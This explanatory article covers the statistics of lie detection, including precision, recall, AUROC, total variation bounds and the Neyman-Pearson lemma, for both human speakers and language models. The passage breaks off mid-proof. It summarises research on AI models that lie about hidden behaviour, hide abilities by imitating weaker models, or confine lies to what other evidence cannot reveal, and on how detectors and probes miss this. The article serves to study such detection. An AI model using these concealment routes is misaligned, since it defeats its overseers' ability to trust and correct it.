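# Why Lie Detectors Cannot Be Perfect: Undetectable Lies, Precision and Recall, and Realistic Accuracy

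## What is a lie, and how is a lie detector scored?

A lie detector is a device or procedure that sorts statements into likely lies and likely truths. The best known is the polygraph, which records a person's breathing, blood pressure, heart rate and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Other methods analyse the speaker's voice or choice of words. More recently, researchers have built lie detectors for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues point out in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026) that a model that hides a wrong goal is much harder to correct than one that pursues it openly, which gives its operators something to act on.

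There are two reasons to doubt that any lie detector could be perfect. First, some lies may leave no trace the detector can observe. Second, when lies do leave traces, honest speech often leaves similar ones, so whoever runs the detector must choose between missing some lies and accusing some honest speakers. To judge how serious these problems are, we need a definition of a lie and a way to count the detector's mistakes.

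### Lies, errors and misleading truths

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false but presents as true. This excludes jokes, irony and lines in a play. On the traditional account, the liar must also intend the listener to believe the statement (*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). The standard counterexample is a frightened witness who denies what he saw to escape the defendant's revenge, knowing that the other evidence is overwhelming and that nobody in court will believe him. Many recent philosophers hold that he is still lying. The first, looser definition is more convenient for lie detection because it can be applied without judging the speaker's intentions towards the audience, only the speaker's belief.

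Because the definition depends on what the speaker believes, a lie can be true by accident. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is somewhere else, but the man has moved to the cemetery, and the guards catch him there. The prisoner lied, even though his statement was true. AI researchers usually exclude such cases. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), for example, defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. The difference rarely matters in tests, which mostly use questions where the speaker is known to believe the correct answer.

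An honest error is the reverse of the prisoner's case, because the speaker believes something false. A politician who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if there are no weapons. Likewise, a language model whose training data ended before an election may name the wrong winner without lying. The same is true of a model that "hallucinates", the usual term for confidently making something up while knowing nothing to the contrary. A lie detector should not flag any of these statements, although a fact-checker would flag them all. A fact-checker would not flag the statement by Sartre's prisoner, because it was true.

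People can also deceive by saying something true. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such an answer a palter. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by AI systems, calls it "pragmatic distortion". A perfect lie detector would clear Mary, because she has said nothing that she believes to be false. John can respond with a narrower question. If he asks whether she saw Valentino last night, she must admit it, refuse to answer or lie.

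Strategic deception means trying to make someone believe something false because that belief serves a goal. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand so that her opponent will fold deceives strategically without making any statement. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, contrast the bluff with simpler ways of misleading. A stick insect's body fools predators, but the insect doesn't decide to fool them. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then go out to play, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. If the dog keeps whining even when its owner is clearly sceptical, the whining is probably a habit, whereas a poker player who believed that her opponent had seen her cards would stop bluffing.

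A machine's output alone cannot show which of these is happening. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses two coins. One decides whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the program announces a trade and a cover-up, which looks like a plot, though nothing in the program favours that result for its effect on the user. Shkolnikov proposes looking for an asymmetry. A model that has made an illegal trade can protect its gains by denying it, but a model that has made no trade gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. If a model favours the profitable falsehood over the pointless one, that is some evidence that the advantage of misleading the user influences its choice.

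Lying and strategic deception overlap, but the bluff is strategic deception without a lie, and the frightened witness lies without hoping to deceive anyone. Most detectors that researchers have tested on AI systems target lies, partly because lies are easier to produce on demand than strategic deception.

### Inferring what the speaker believes

Anyone with access to the facts can check whether a statement is false, but the person who builds or tests a detector has to infer what the speaker believed at the time.

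Experimenters can do this with human volunteers by asking some to give their real opinion on a question and others to argue for the opposite. With language models, the usual method is to ask the same question twice. Hopkins and colleagues first ask the model a question in neutral terms and record the answer as its belief, then ask again under pressure. In one of their examples, a model correctly says which method cracks passwords quickly, but gives a different, wrong answer once the user adds that he wants to get into his boss's email. Such a contradiction makes the second answer a candidate lie, which another model then reviews with access to the full facts. Cooney and colleagues use a similar method with trivia, keeping only the questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt before they instruct or tempt it to answer falsely.

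Both procedures assume that the model's belief stays the same when the context changes. Philosophers and AI researchers still dispute to what extent language models can be said to have beliefs. In practice, "the model believes X" means something like "the model answers X when it has no reason to say otherwise".

### What a detector can observe

A lie detector can only infer what a speaker believes from indirect evidence. For a human speaker, this evidence may include their words, answers to follow-up questions, voice, pauses, facial expressions and gestures. A polygraph adds measurements of bodily reactions that an observer would mostly miss, such as changes in heart rate or in how well the skin conducts electricity.

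A language model has no body, but it offers some evidence that a person does not. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors that between them use most of it:

- A separate language model acts as a judge. It reads the whole conversation, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. The judge does not see the operator's instructions, where an order to lie might stand.
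- A statistical classifier works from follow-up questions. After a suspect statement the researchers ask the model 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with it, and the classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no".
- An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the internal numerical states that it computes on the way to each word. One probe in the comparison averages its score over the words of the reply.
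- Another activation probe works on a follow-up question. The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe scores the activations at the moment the model answers yes or no. The model may deny everything; what the probe uses is its internal state during the denial.

Whether a lie can be undetectable depends partly on what counts as behaviour. Here, behaviour means anything the speaker says, writes or does, including follow-up answers, tone and gesture. It also includes a model's chain of thought, which is text the model writes. A model can lie without stating the lie in that text. The probabilities of a model's possible answers count too, since anyone could estimate them by asking the same question thousands of times under the same conditions. Activations are not behaviour, because two models could produce the same text through different internal processes,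 and only someone with access to those internals could tell them apart. Polygraph readings fall somewhere between, since a racing heart is not something a speaker says or does, but it is also only a distant effect of the thought that caused it.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Nearly every detector turns its evidence into a score, where a higher number means a likelier lie, and flags a statement as a lie if the score is above a threshold. In Cooney and colleagues' comparison, the judge model grades its confidence from 0 to 10, and they counted grades of 8 or more as flags. For the activation probes, they set the threshold so that only 1% of a model's replies to a collection of everyday requests would be flagged. Hopkins and colleagues asked some of their judges for a score between 1 and 100. The score depends on the evidence and how well the detector uses it, but the operator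 chooses the threshold and can change it without changing anything else.

Once there is a threshold, each statement ends in one of four ways. A flagged lie is a true positive and a missed lie a false negative. A flagged honest statement is a false positive, in plain words a false accusation, and an honest statement that passes is a true negative. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies:

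| | Lies | Honest statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all examined statements that are lies, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. It depends on the speakers and the situation, not on the detector.

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of lies that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so neither would change if lies became rarer or more common, as long as the detector treated each kind of statement as before.

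Precision is the share of flagged statements that are lies. In the top row, 80 of the 170 flagged statements are lies, so precision is about 47%, and more than half of this detector's accusations are false. Precision is easy to confuse with recall, the share of lies that are flagged, because both fractions have the 80 caught lies as the numerator. An employer or a judge looking at a flagged statement needs to know how likely it is to be a lie. This is the precision, which depends on the base rate and the threshold as well as on the quality of the scores.

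Accuracy is the share of all statements that the detector gets right. The detector in the table catches 80 lies and clears 810 honest statements, so it is right about 890 of 1,000, or 89%. A detector that never flags anything would be right about all 900 honest statements and wrong about all 100 lies, so its accuracy would be 90% even though it catches no lies. Its accuracy rises as lies become rarer, reaching 99% at a base rate of 1%.

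Balanced accuracy repairs this by giving lies and honest statements equal weight. It is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest statements passed:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

The detector in the table has a balanced accuracy of (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85. The one that never flags anything scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, and a detector that flags everything also scores 0.5. A detector that flags statements by tossing a coin, even a biased one, scores 0.5 on average because it flags lies and honest statements at the same rate, so 0.5 counts as chance. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy for their detectors because it does not depend on how many lies a test contains. However, balanced accuracy does not show how many accusations will be false when lies are rare. The detector in the table, for example, has a precision of 47% despite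 its balanced accuracy of 0.85.

### AUROC

All the measures so far, apart from the base rate, describe a detector at one threshold. Researchers often want to know how good the scores are before choosing a threshold, and for this they use the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every lie scores higher than every honest statement, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

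For example, if two lies score 90 and 60, and three honest statements score 70, 60 and 20, there are six pairs of a lie and an honest statement. Each pair counts as one point if the lie scores higher and half a point if the scores tie. The lie at 90 scores higher than all three honest statements, which gives three points. The lie at 60 scores lower than the statement at 70, ties with the one at 60 and scores higher than the one at 20, which gives one and a half. The total is 4.5 out of 6, an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom, and the area under it equals the probability just described.

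Hopkins and colleagues chose AUROC over accuracy because a detector can rank statements well but have a badly placed threshold, which would lower its accuracy. But the threshold still affects the results for anyone who uses the detector. In the small example, a threshold of 80 catches one of the two lies and flags no honest statements, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. A threshold of 95 flags nothing, and balanced accuracy drops to 0.5. The AUROC is 0.75 in both cases.

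This happens in real tests. Cooney and colleagues tested one of their activation probes on "model organisms", here models they had deliberately trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. The probe's median AUROC was 0.75. At the threshold they had set beforehand, its median balanced accuracy was 0.52, which corresponds to flagging lies only four percentage points more often than honest statements. A better threshold must have existed. If recall never exceeds the false positive rate by more than *j*, the AUROC cannot be higher than 1 − (1 − *j*)²/2, so any detector with an AUROC of 0.75 can reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.65 at some threshold. But finding that threshold requires labelled lies from the same setting, and an operator looking for an unknown kind of lie has none.

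Two detectors with the same AUROC can also perform very differently at the thresholds people care about most. Suppose detector A gives half of all lies a higher score than any honest statement, and scores the other half exactly as it scores honest statements. Detector B gives half of all honest statements a lower score than any lie, and scores the other half exactly as it scores lies. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. If an operator requires a false positive rate of 1%, detector A still catches about half of the lies, but detector B catches only 2% of them. Detector B is therefore close to useless where false accusations do serious harm, as they do in a courtroom or in any system that checks millions of honest messages.

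AUROC makes it possible to compare kinds of evidence without choosing a threshold. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small classifiers to spot lies by four language models instructed to deceive, and varied what the classifiers could use. With 3,000 example conversations but no activations, the average AUROC was 0.90. With only 100 conversations plus the activations from the layer nearest the output, it was 0.92, and with that layer and all 3,000 conversations it was 0.98. These figures are for lies of the same type the classifiers were trained on. They suggest that access to activations helps a good deal, though text alone worked well for some models. Using the reply text, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 on one model to 0.91 on another.

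Detectors that use a model's activations may have a larger advantage over detectors that use only its behaviour when the model lies confidently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compared one model's honest answers with its deliberately wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, and grouped the wrong answers by how confidently the model gave them. A detector that used only the probabilities of the model's possible answers fell from an AUROC of 0.99 on the least confident falsehoods to 0.68 on the most confident, because the probabilities for a confident falsehood look much like those for a confident truth. A detector that used activations stayed near 0.95 throughout. The experiment covered only one model under one kind of instruction, and the behavioural detector still did better than chance on the most confident falsehoods.

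## Could a lie look exactly like an honest statement?

Two witnesses testify at the same trial. Each says "The shop was empty when I left" in the same tone, with the same short pause before "empty" and the same pulse. One believes it, but the other knows that a friend of his was still inside. A lie detector that has only the words, the tone, the pause and the pulse gets the same input for both, so it gives both the same score. It must either flag both witnesses, including the honest one, or clear both and miss the lie.

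In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A detector's score depends only on what the detector observes.
2. At least one lie produces exactly the same observations as some honest statement.
3. So the detector gives this lie and this honest statement the same score (from 1 and 2).
4. A detector flags a statement if its score is above the threshold, and otherwise passes it.
5. So at any threshold the detector either misses the lie or accuses the honest speaker (from 3 and 4).

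Step 1 is close to a definition. It still holds if a detector adds a random number to its scores, because the two statements are then equally likely to be flagged. Step 4 only describes what a threshold does. That leaves step 2, which is a claim about how speakers behave, so logic alone cannot show whether it is true.

For some detectors, step 2 is clearly true. A smuggler's tick beside "nothing to declare" on a customs form looks the same as an honest tourist's, so a detector that sees only the form cannot tell them apart. But a customs officer can also open the suitcase, so whether a lie is undetectable depends on what the detector can observe. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise defines equivalence relative to an evaluation. Two hypotheses about a model are "behaviorally equivalent" under an evaluation if they give the same probability to everything it could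 record. They may still predict different behaviour in situations that the evaluation leaves out.

### Three theorems and their assumptions

Researchers have proved versions of this argument for AI systems, though none of the three theorems below is about lies in the strict sense.

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, ask whether a model's written chain of thought produced its answer or merely accompanies it. One way to test this is by intervening, for example by editing a step of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. The full record of interventions and responses is the model's intervention-response profile, and a "behavioral detector" calculates its score from this profile alone. They prove that if a model with genuine reasoning and a model with decorative reasoning have identical profiles, every behavioral detector gives them the same score. The proof takes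 one line, since a function cannot return two different values for the same input. Mohammad and colleagues point out that neither a larger detector nor more data from the same interventions would help. Only a new kind of intervention or a look at the model's internals could. However, the theorem assumes identical profiles and gives no reason to think that any two real models have them.

*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) constructs a lie that looks exactly like an honest statement, using two classifiers that each report a decision and explain it. One recognises cats and dogs correctly but reports every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, with an explanation that fits the false label. The other is honest but was trained on data with the two labels swapped. Both give the same reports and explanations, so nobody can tell them apart from their outputs.

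This theorem applies only if the observer knows nothing about cats and dogs and has no correctly labelled examples. Anyone who has seen a dog would notice that something was wrong, although they might not know whether to blame the classifier or its training data. The lie must also be consistent. Schneider and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an observer can expose some inconsistent deceptions without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose a system that screens job applications never mentions gender in its explanations. If two applications differ only in the applicant's gender and the system accepts one and rejects the other, gender influenced the decision and the explanations are false. The observer only has to find such a pair, which gets easier as the number of applications grows.

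The most general version comes from Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, which is about models that hide an ability. Mahran describes each agent by which inputs it can tell apart. If two inputs look the same to an evaluator, it must give both the same verdict. He derives from this that if a strong model can tell apart every pair of inputs that a weaker model can, there is a way for the strong model to give exactly the weaker model's reply to every input. No evaluator that reads only replies could then distinguish the two models, however perceptive it was and whatever it asked.

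Mahran's theorem assumes that each reply depends only on the current input, with no memory of earlier questions. That isn't true of a witness under cross-examination. The theorem also proves only that a perfect imitation exists, not that the strong model could work out what it requires. A liar has the same problem, because he has to know what an honest witness would say to each question, including questions he did not expect.

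Mahran also observes that any behaviour could come from some agent with nothing to hide. So behaviour is evidence of concealment only if we assume something about how honest agents behave. For example, a stammer suggests a lie only if honest speakers stammer less often than liars.

### When lies and honest statements partly overlap

In practice most clues, like the stammer, occur among both liars and honest speakers, but more often among liars. The two groups therefore overlap without being identical, so the best possible detector is better than guessing but not perfect. The more the groups overlap, the less accurate it can be.

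The standard measure is the total variation distance, or TV. Take any set *E* of possible observations, such as "the speaker pauses for more than two seconds". Let *P*(*E*) be the probability that a lie produces an observation in *E*, and *Q*(*E*) the probability that an honest statement does. TV is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any choice of *E*:

TV = max |*P*(*E*) − *Q*(*E*)|

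The total variation distance between lies and honest statements is 0 if both produce every observation equally often, and 1 if they have no observations in common. For a short list of possible observations, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between each observation's probability given a lie and its probability given an honest statement.

The best balanced accuracy follows almost directly. Once the operator has set a threshold, the detector flags a certain set of observations, *F*. Its recall is *P*(*F*) and its false positive rate is *Q*(*F*), so

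balanced accuracy = (1 + *P*(*F*) − *Q*(*F*)) / 2.

By the definition of TV, the gap *P*(*F*) − *Q*(*F*) cannot exceed TV, and it equals TV if the detector flags exactly the observations that are more probable from a liar than from an honest speaker. So the best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. Equivalently, the false positive rate and the share of missed lies add up to at least 1 − TV, which *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) states as Le Cam's lemma.

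There is a similar limit on the AUROC. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved it for detectors that try to tell machine-written text from human text, but their proof uses nothing about text and holds for any two distributions:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

This is the limit on the AUROC given earlier, with TV as the largest possible gap between recall and the false positive rate. It follows from plotting recall against the false positive rate in a unit square. The curve never rises above a line that starts at height TV on the left edge, climbs at 45 degrees to the top of the square, and then runs flat. The part of the square above this line is a right triangle whose two shorter sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from the square's area of 1 gives the limit.

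### A worked example

Suppose a detector can observe only whether a speaker answers calmly, answers hesitantly or falls silent first. Honest speakers and liars do so with these probabilities:

| | Calm | Hesitant | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest speakers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Liars | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The differences are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, so TV is half of 0.6, or 0.3. Hesitation and silence are both more common among liars, so the best rule is to flag both. This catches 70% of the lies and accuses 40% of the honest speakers, for a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. Flagging only the silent speakers would catch 30% of the lies and accuse 10% of the honest speakers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.60. No analysis can do better than 0.65, because the detector has no other information.

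To compute the AUROC, we score silence highest, hesitation next and calm lowest, then draw one liar and one honest speaker at random. The liar scores higher if he is hesitant and the honest speaker is calm (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24), or if he is silent and the honest speaker is not (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27). They tie with probability 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.33, and ties count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.24 + 0.27 + 0.33/2 = 0.675.

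The AUROC bound for a TV of 0.3 is higher, at 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755. Chakraborty and colleagues claim that the best detector always reaches this bound, but this example shows that the claim is too strong. A detector reaches the bound only if its recall exceeds its false positive rate by the full 0.3 all along the sloping part of the line. In this example, the gap is 0.3 at only one threshold, which is enough for the best balanced accuracy but not for the AUROC bound.

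Other speakers with the same TV do reach the bound. Suppose 30% of liars blush and no honest speaker does, 30% of honest speakers laugh and no liar does, and everyone else behaves alike. The TV is again 0.3, but the AUROC is now 0.755. At the other extreme, a detector that can only sort statements into "more like a lie" and "more like the truth" has an AUROC equal to its balanced accuracy, 0.65. The best detector's AUROC can therefore be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.755 when the TV is 0.3.

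Under these limits, a reliable detector needs a high TV. Sadasivan and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants to catch 90% of cases with a false positive rate of 1%, which requires a TV of at least 0.89. Even an AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of about 0.55, well above the 0.3 in the earlier example.

The limits apply even to a detector built with the exact rates at which liars and honest speakers produce each observation. A real detector has to estimate those rates from examples and will usually do worse.

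### Can more evidence remove the overlap?

Additional evidence never reduces TV, because a detector could always ignore it, but it may not increase TV either. For example, a second camera that films the same witness from the same angle doesn't help. Mahran shows that a second observer improves on the first only if it distinguishes at least one pair of cases that the first confuses.

The simplest way to give the detector more evidence is to add statements from the same speaker. Suppose each speaker in the example makes several statements, either all lies or all honest, and their manner in each is independent of the others. TV rises from 0.3 with one statement to 0.39 with two and 0.45 with three. With 50 it is above 0.94, so the best balanced accuracy is above 0.97. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the overlap shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of independent samples, unless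 the two distributions are identical. In that case, TV stays at 0 however many samples the detector has.

This reasoning suits their own example, an operator who has hundreds of posts from an account that may be a bot. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that samples are often correlated, and that a teacher who suspects a student of using AI cannot ask for dozens more essays. The assumption that samples are independent is even harder to defend for lies. Someone who is calm by temperament will probably be calm at every question, so the tenth calm answer adds little to the first. A witness may also tell one lie among 49 true statements, and pooling all 50 then hides the lie.

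The two problems also differ in whether TV can be increased deliberately. The developer of a language model can do this with a watermark, which makes the model favour certain words so that its text becomes recognisable. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, describes this as adding an artificial shift between the two distributions. A lie detector's developer has no way to watermark lies, so the detector has to rely on whatever differences already exist between lies and honest statements.

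If the overlap is in the speaker's manner, the obvious remedy is to look at other evidence. BioMed Central's *What a liar looks like* describes ALIED, a theory that people judge lies poorly because reliable clues are scarce, and that their guesses are sensible given the clues they have. If the theory is right, giving people better evidence will help more than training them to read faces. Moore (2016) notes that police investigators often rely on the background facts and on what they know of the speaker's motives.

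Fact-checking helps because lies are more often false than honest statements. But it cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. If somebody was in the shop, both witnesses said something false, so the police still need evidence of what each one knew. A text message from the liar telling his friend to stay hidden would be enough.

Unexpected questions can provide evidence of this kind. An honest witness can answer from memory, while a liar has to invent answers that fit both his story and the known facts. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models by asking a complex question and a simpler, related one in the same conversation. If the model answers the simple question correctly but contradicts that answer on the complex one, the paper counts this as deceptive. A model that was merely misinformed should get both wrong. The comparison can reveal deception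 even when neither answer looks suspicious alone. It isn't conclusive, since a model might also contradict itself because it reasoned badly about the complex question.

Questioning achieves more when the liar has to invent more, so a small lie inside a true story leaves a questioner much less to find than an invented alibi does. The second witness was in the shop, so he can truthfully describe the lights, the till and the weather. He has to change only the fact that his friend was there and whatever follows from it. Someone who was never in the shop would have to make up nearly everything.

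Evidence that the speaker cannot influence is particularly useful. Mahran considers a model that controls one source of evidence, such as its written reasoning, but not others, such as a system log. If the evaluator checks that all the sources agree, the model can hide only facts that the other sources would not reveal. At the trial, the witness controls his testimony but not the shop's security camera, so he can safely lie only about what happened outside its view.

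For language models, activations are the most promising extra source of evidence. In the earlier experiment on confident falsehoods, using them removed most of the overlap left by the answer probabilities. But finding no sign of lying in a model's activations would not prove that it was honest. A probe condenses thousands of numbers into a single score, so two different internal states can receive the same score. Mahran points out that a difference in scores proves the states differ, but equal scores leave open whether they do.

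### Internals without a common sign of lying

Smith and colleagues argue that even complete access to a model's internals may not be enough to tell a lie from an honest statement. A model that says something it disbelieves presumably differs somewhere from one that believes it, but a probe trained on some lies can recognise others only if the lies have something in common inside the model. They compare this with interrogation, which works, to the extent that it does, because people tend to be more stressed when they lie. Lying doesn't require stress, so an interrogator who relies on signs of it will miss a relaxed liar.

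Lies would be easiest to detect if a model had some internal feature that was active whenever it lied. A feature that tracked whether a statement was true, whoever made it, would be almost as good, because a detector could compare it with what the model said. In 2025, Smith and colleagues also thought that the models of the time could seldom carry out a complicated deception without first writing out the plan in their chain of thought, which gave these models a shared sign of deception outside their activations. The researchers were not sure this would last.

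Their first example of a harder case is a lookup table. Someone could store a language model's answers to a vast number of questions, then discard the model and keep only a program that looks up the stored answer to each question. An outside observer might count some of these answers as strategic deception. But the program stores every answer under an arbitrary code, and the codes of the deceptive answers have no pattern that would help anyone find the rest. Someone who already knew the right answers could still pick out the false ones, but that would be fact-checking, with no help from the program's internals.

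No such program could exist in full. Storing every possible answer of even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a smaller table would soon run out of answers under questioning. Smith and colleagues use the example to show that deceptive behaviour doesn't logically require a shared internal cause. They add that a real system might work partly this way, with separate mechanisms for different situations.

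The honest and deceptive entries in the table don't overlap, so a complete list of the deceptive ones would separate the two groups perfectly, and TV would be 1. The obstacle is that nobody could write the list without first identifying every deceptive answer by other means. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a similar gap in text detection. Computer programs choose "random" words using a hidden starting number, the seed. A detector with unlimited computing power could exploit this to recognise machine text almost without error, but one that runs in a realistic amount of time could not. They therefore define a version of TV that counts only differences an efficient detector could find. This version can be much smaller than the ordinary TV, and it is the one that limits real detectors.

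The other example from Smith and colleagues is more realistic. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that the piece behind it attacks. An opponent could notice the habit and prepare for it. But the program need not have any internal representation of a discovered attack. It plays each one because its search found that the move leads to the best positions. Similarly, an AI system that searched for the words that best achieved its goal might regularly deceive people without any internal state that represented deceiving them. Smith and colleagues call such deception "tacit".

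They don't think today's language models work quite like a chess program, but they suggest that a model which reasoned in its activations instead of in words might resemble one in some respects. The chess example also gives a detector more to work with than the lookup table does. If the system searched through what its listener would come to believe, a detector might look for that search, although honest teachers also think about what their listeners will believe.

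### Why "likely impossible" and not "proved impossible"

All these theorems are conditional. If some lie matches some honest statement in everything a detector observes, the detector cannot be perfect, and the more lies and honest statements overlap, the lower the maximum score any detector can reach. Whether they overlap, and by how much, is an empirical question.

The question is also hard to answer directly, because calculating TV for written statements requires the probability of every possible text from a liar and from an honest speaker. Sadasivan and colleagues faced the same problem with machine-written text. They could calculate TV exactly only for a toy language. For real text, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of sequences of words.

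Experiments can refute a claim that lies are undetectable, but they can hardly ever prove one. If a detector catches 80% of the lies in a test and flags 10% of the honest statements, the total variation distance (TV) between those lies and honest statements must be at least 0.7, apart from sampling error. The overlap is therefore limited, at least for lies like those in the test. A bad result shows much less, because a better detector might find differences that this one missed.

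At least one experiment found no overlap between lies and honest answers. *Rift* (2026) had two small language models play a bluffing game in which they had to make the user believe something false and could choose the lie themselves. It compared each lie with the same model's truthful answer about the same fact, and a single score ranked every lie above every truthful answer, even when the instructions told the models to sound natural and avoid suspicion. The test covered only 24 facts for one model and 11 for the other, and the game always gave the model an explicit reason to lie, so the result may not extend to other lies. But it is a clear reason not to assume that lies and honest answers must overlap.

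There are other reasons to expect overlap. Many statements are short, and a one-word "no" can contain few clues. Honest speakers vary a great deal, and some are as nervous as any liar. Liars also have a reason to remove whatever clues they know about. Above all, if even one kind of lie by any speaker the detector might examine sometimes matches an honest statement, the detector cannot be perfect. A perfect detector is therefore very probably impossible, although nobody has proved it.

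The same reasoning allows for good detectors. If TV were 0.99, no detector could be perfect, but the best one would still have a balanced accuracy of 0.995. Smith and colleagues have doubts about how researchers currently test detectors, but they believe that strategic deception by AI systems is identifiable in principle, as it is in intelligent animals.

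## Why does catching more lies mean accusing more honest speakers?

When lies and honest statements get overlapping scores, an operator who wants to catch more lies has to lower the threshold, which also flags more honest statements. How many more depends on the detector, but a simple model shows the usual pattern.

Suppose that the scores of honest statements follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0. The scores of lies follow one with mean 2, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.92. Suppose also that 10% of statements are lies. Out of 1,000 statements, the detector flags these numbers on average:

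| Threshold | Lies flagged (of 100) | Honest statements flagged (of 900) | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.326 | 37 | 9 | 1% | 81% |
| 1.645 | 64 | 45 | 5% | 59% |
| 1 | 84 | 143 | 16% | 37% |
| 0.355 | 95 | 325 | 36% | 23% |
| −0.326 | 99 | 565 | 63% | 15% |

As there are 100 lies, the second column is also the recall in percent.

As the threshold drops, each additional lie caught comes with more false accusations. Lowering it from 2.326 to 1.645 catches 27 more lies but means accusing 36 more honest speakers, or about 1.3 per lie. The next reduction adds about five false accusations per additional lie, the one after that about 17, and the last about 60. The ratio rises because most statements with very high scores are lies, but a lower threshold also flags statements with middling scores, most of which are honest.

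The trade-off holds for score distributions of any shape, not just bell curves. Lowering the threshold keeps every existing flag and may add new ones, so recall and the false positive rate each rise or stay the same. The operator catches more lies without flagging more honest statements only when the newly flagged scores all come from lies.

### The ROC curve

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, showing the trade-off at every threshold. A threshold so high that the detector flags nothing gives the bottom left corner of the plot, and one so low that it flags everything gives the top right corner. A detector that flags a fixed share of cases at random gives a point on the diagonal between them. The curve for the model climbs steeply, to a recall of 37% at a false positive rate of 1% and 64% at 5%, and then flattens.

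The slope of the curve at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio of the score at that threshold, which is how common the score is among lies divided by how common it is among honest statements. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives

likelihood ratio of score *x* = e^(2*x* − 2).

Lowering the threshold slightly from 2.326 raises recall about 14 times as much as it raises the false positive rate. At a threshold of 1, the two rise equally fast. Below 1, the false positive rate rises faster than recall, so balanced accuracy is highest at a threshold of 1, where it is 0.84.

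Changing the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve. To catch more lies at the same false positive rate, the operator needs a detector with a higher curve. For example, if the average lie scored 3 instead of 2, recall at a false positive rate of 5% would rise from 64% to 91%.

### Why flagging by likelihood ratio is optimal

A detector could also use a more complicated rule than a threshold, such as flagging scores between 1 and 2 and scores above 3. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which rule gives the highest recall for a given limit on the false positive rate. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best rule is to flag observations whose likelihood ratio is above a cutoff, with the cutoff set so that the false positive rate just reaches the limit.

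Flagging an observation catches some lies but also accuses some honest speakers. The likelihood ratio is the share of lies caught divided by the share of honest statements wrongly flagged. The best way to catch lies within a fixed limit on false accusations is to flag the observations with the highest ratios first and work down until the limit is reached.

In the earlier example, speakers answer calmly, answer hesitantly or fall silent before answering. Liars fall silent three times as often as honest speakers (30% against 10%), hesitate 1.33 times as often (40% against 30%) and are calm half as often (30% against 60%). If the operator accepts a false positive rate of up to 10%, flagging all the silent speakers reaches that limit and catches 30% of lies. Flagging a random third of the hesitant speakers instead would also reach the limit but catch only 13%. If the limit is 25%, the best rule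 is to flag all the silent speakers and a random half of the hesitant ones, which catches 50%.

To prove this, let *F* be the set of observations that the likelihood-ratio rule with cutoff *k* flags, and let *G* be the set that another rule with an equal or lower false positive rate flags. The two rules differ only on observations that exactly one of them flags.

1. Every observation in *F* but not in *G* has a likelihood ratio above *k*. So this part of *F* adds at least *k* times as much to recall as it adds to the false positive rate.
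2. Every observation in *G* but not in *F* has a likelihood ratio of *k* or less. So this part of *G* adds at most *k* times as much to recall as it adds to the false positive rate.
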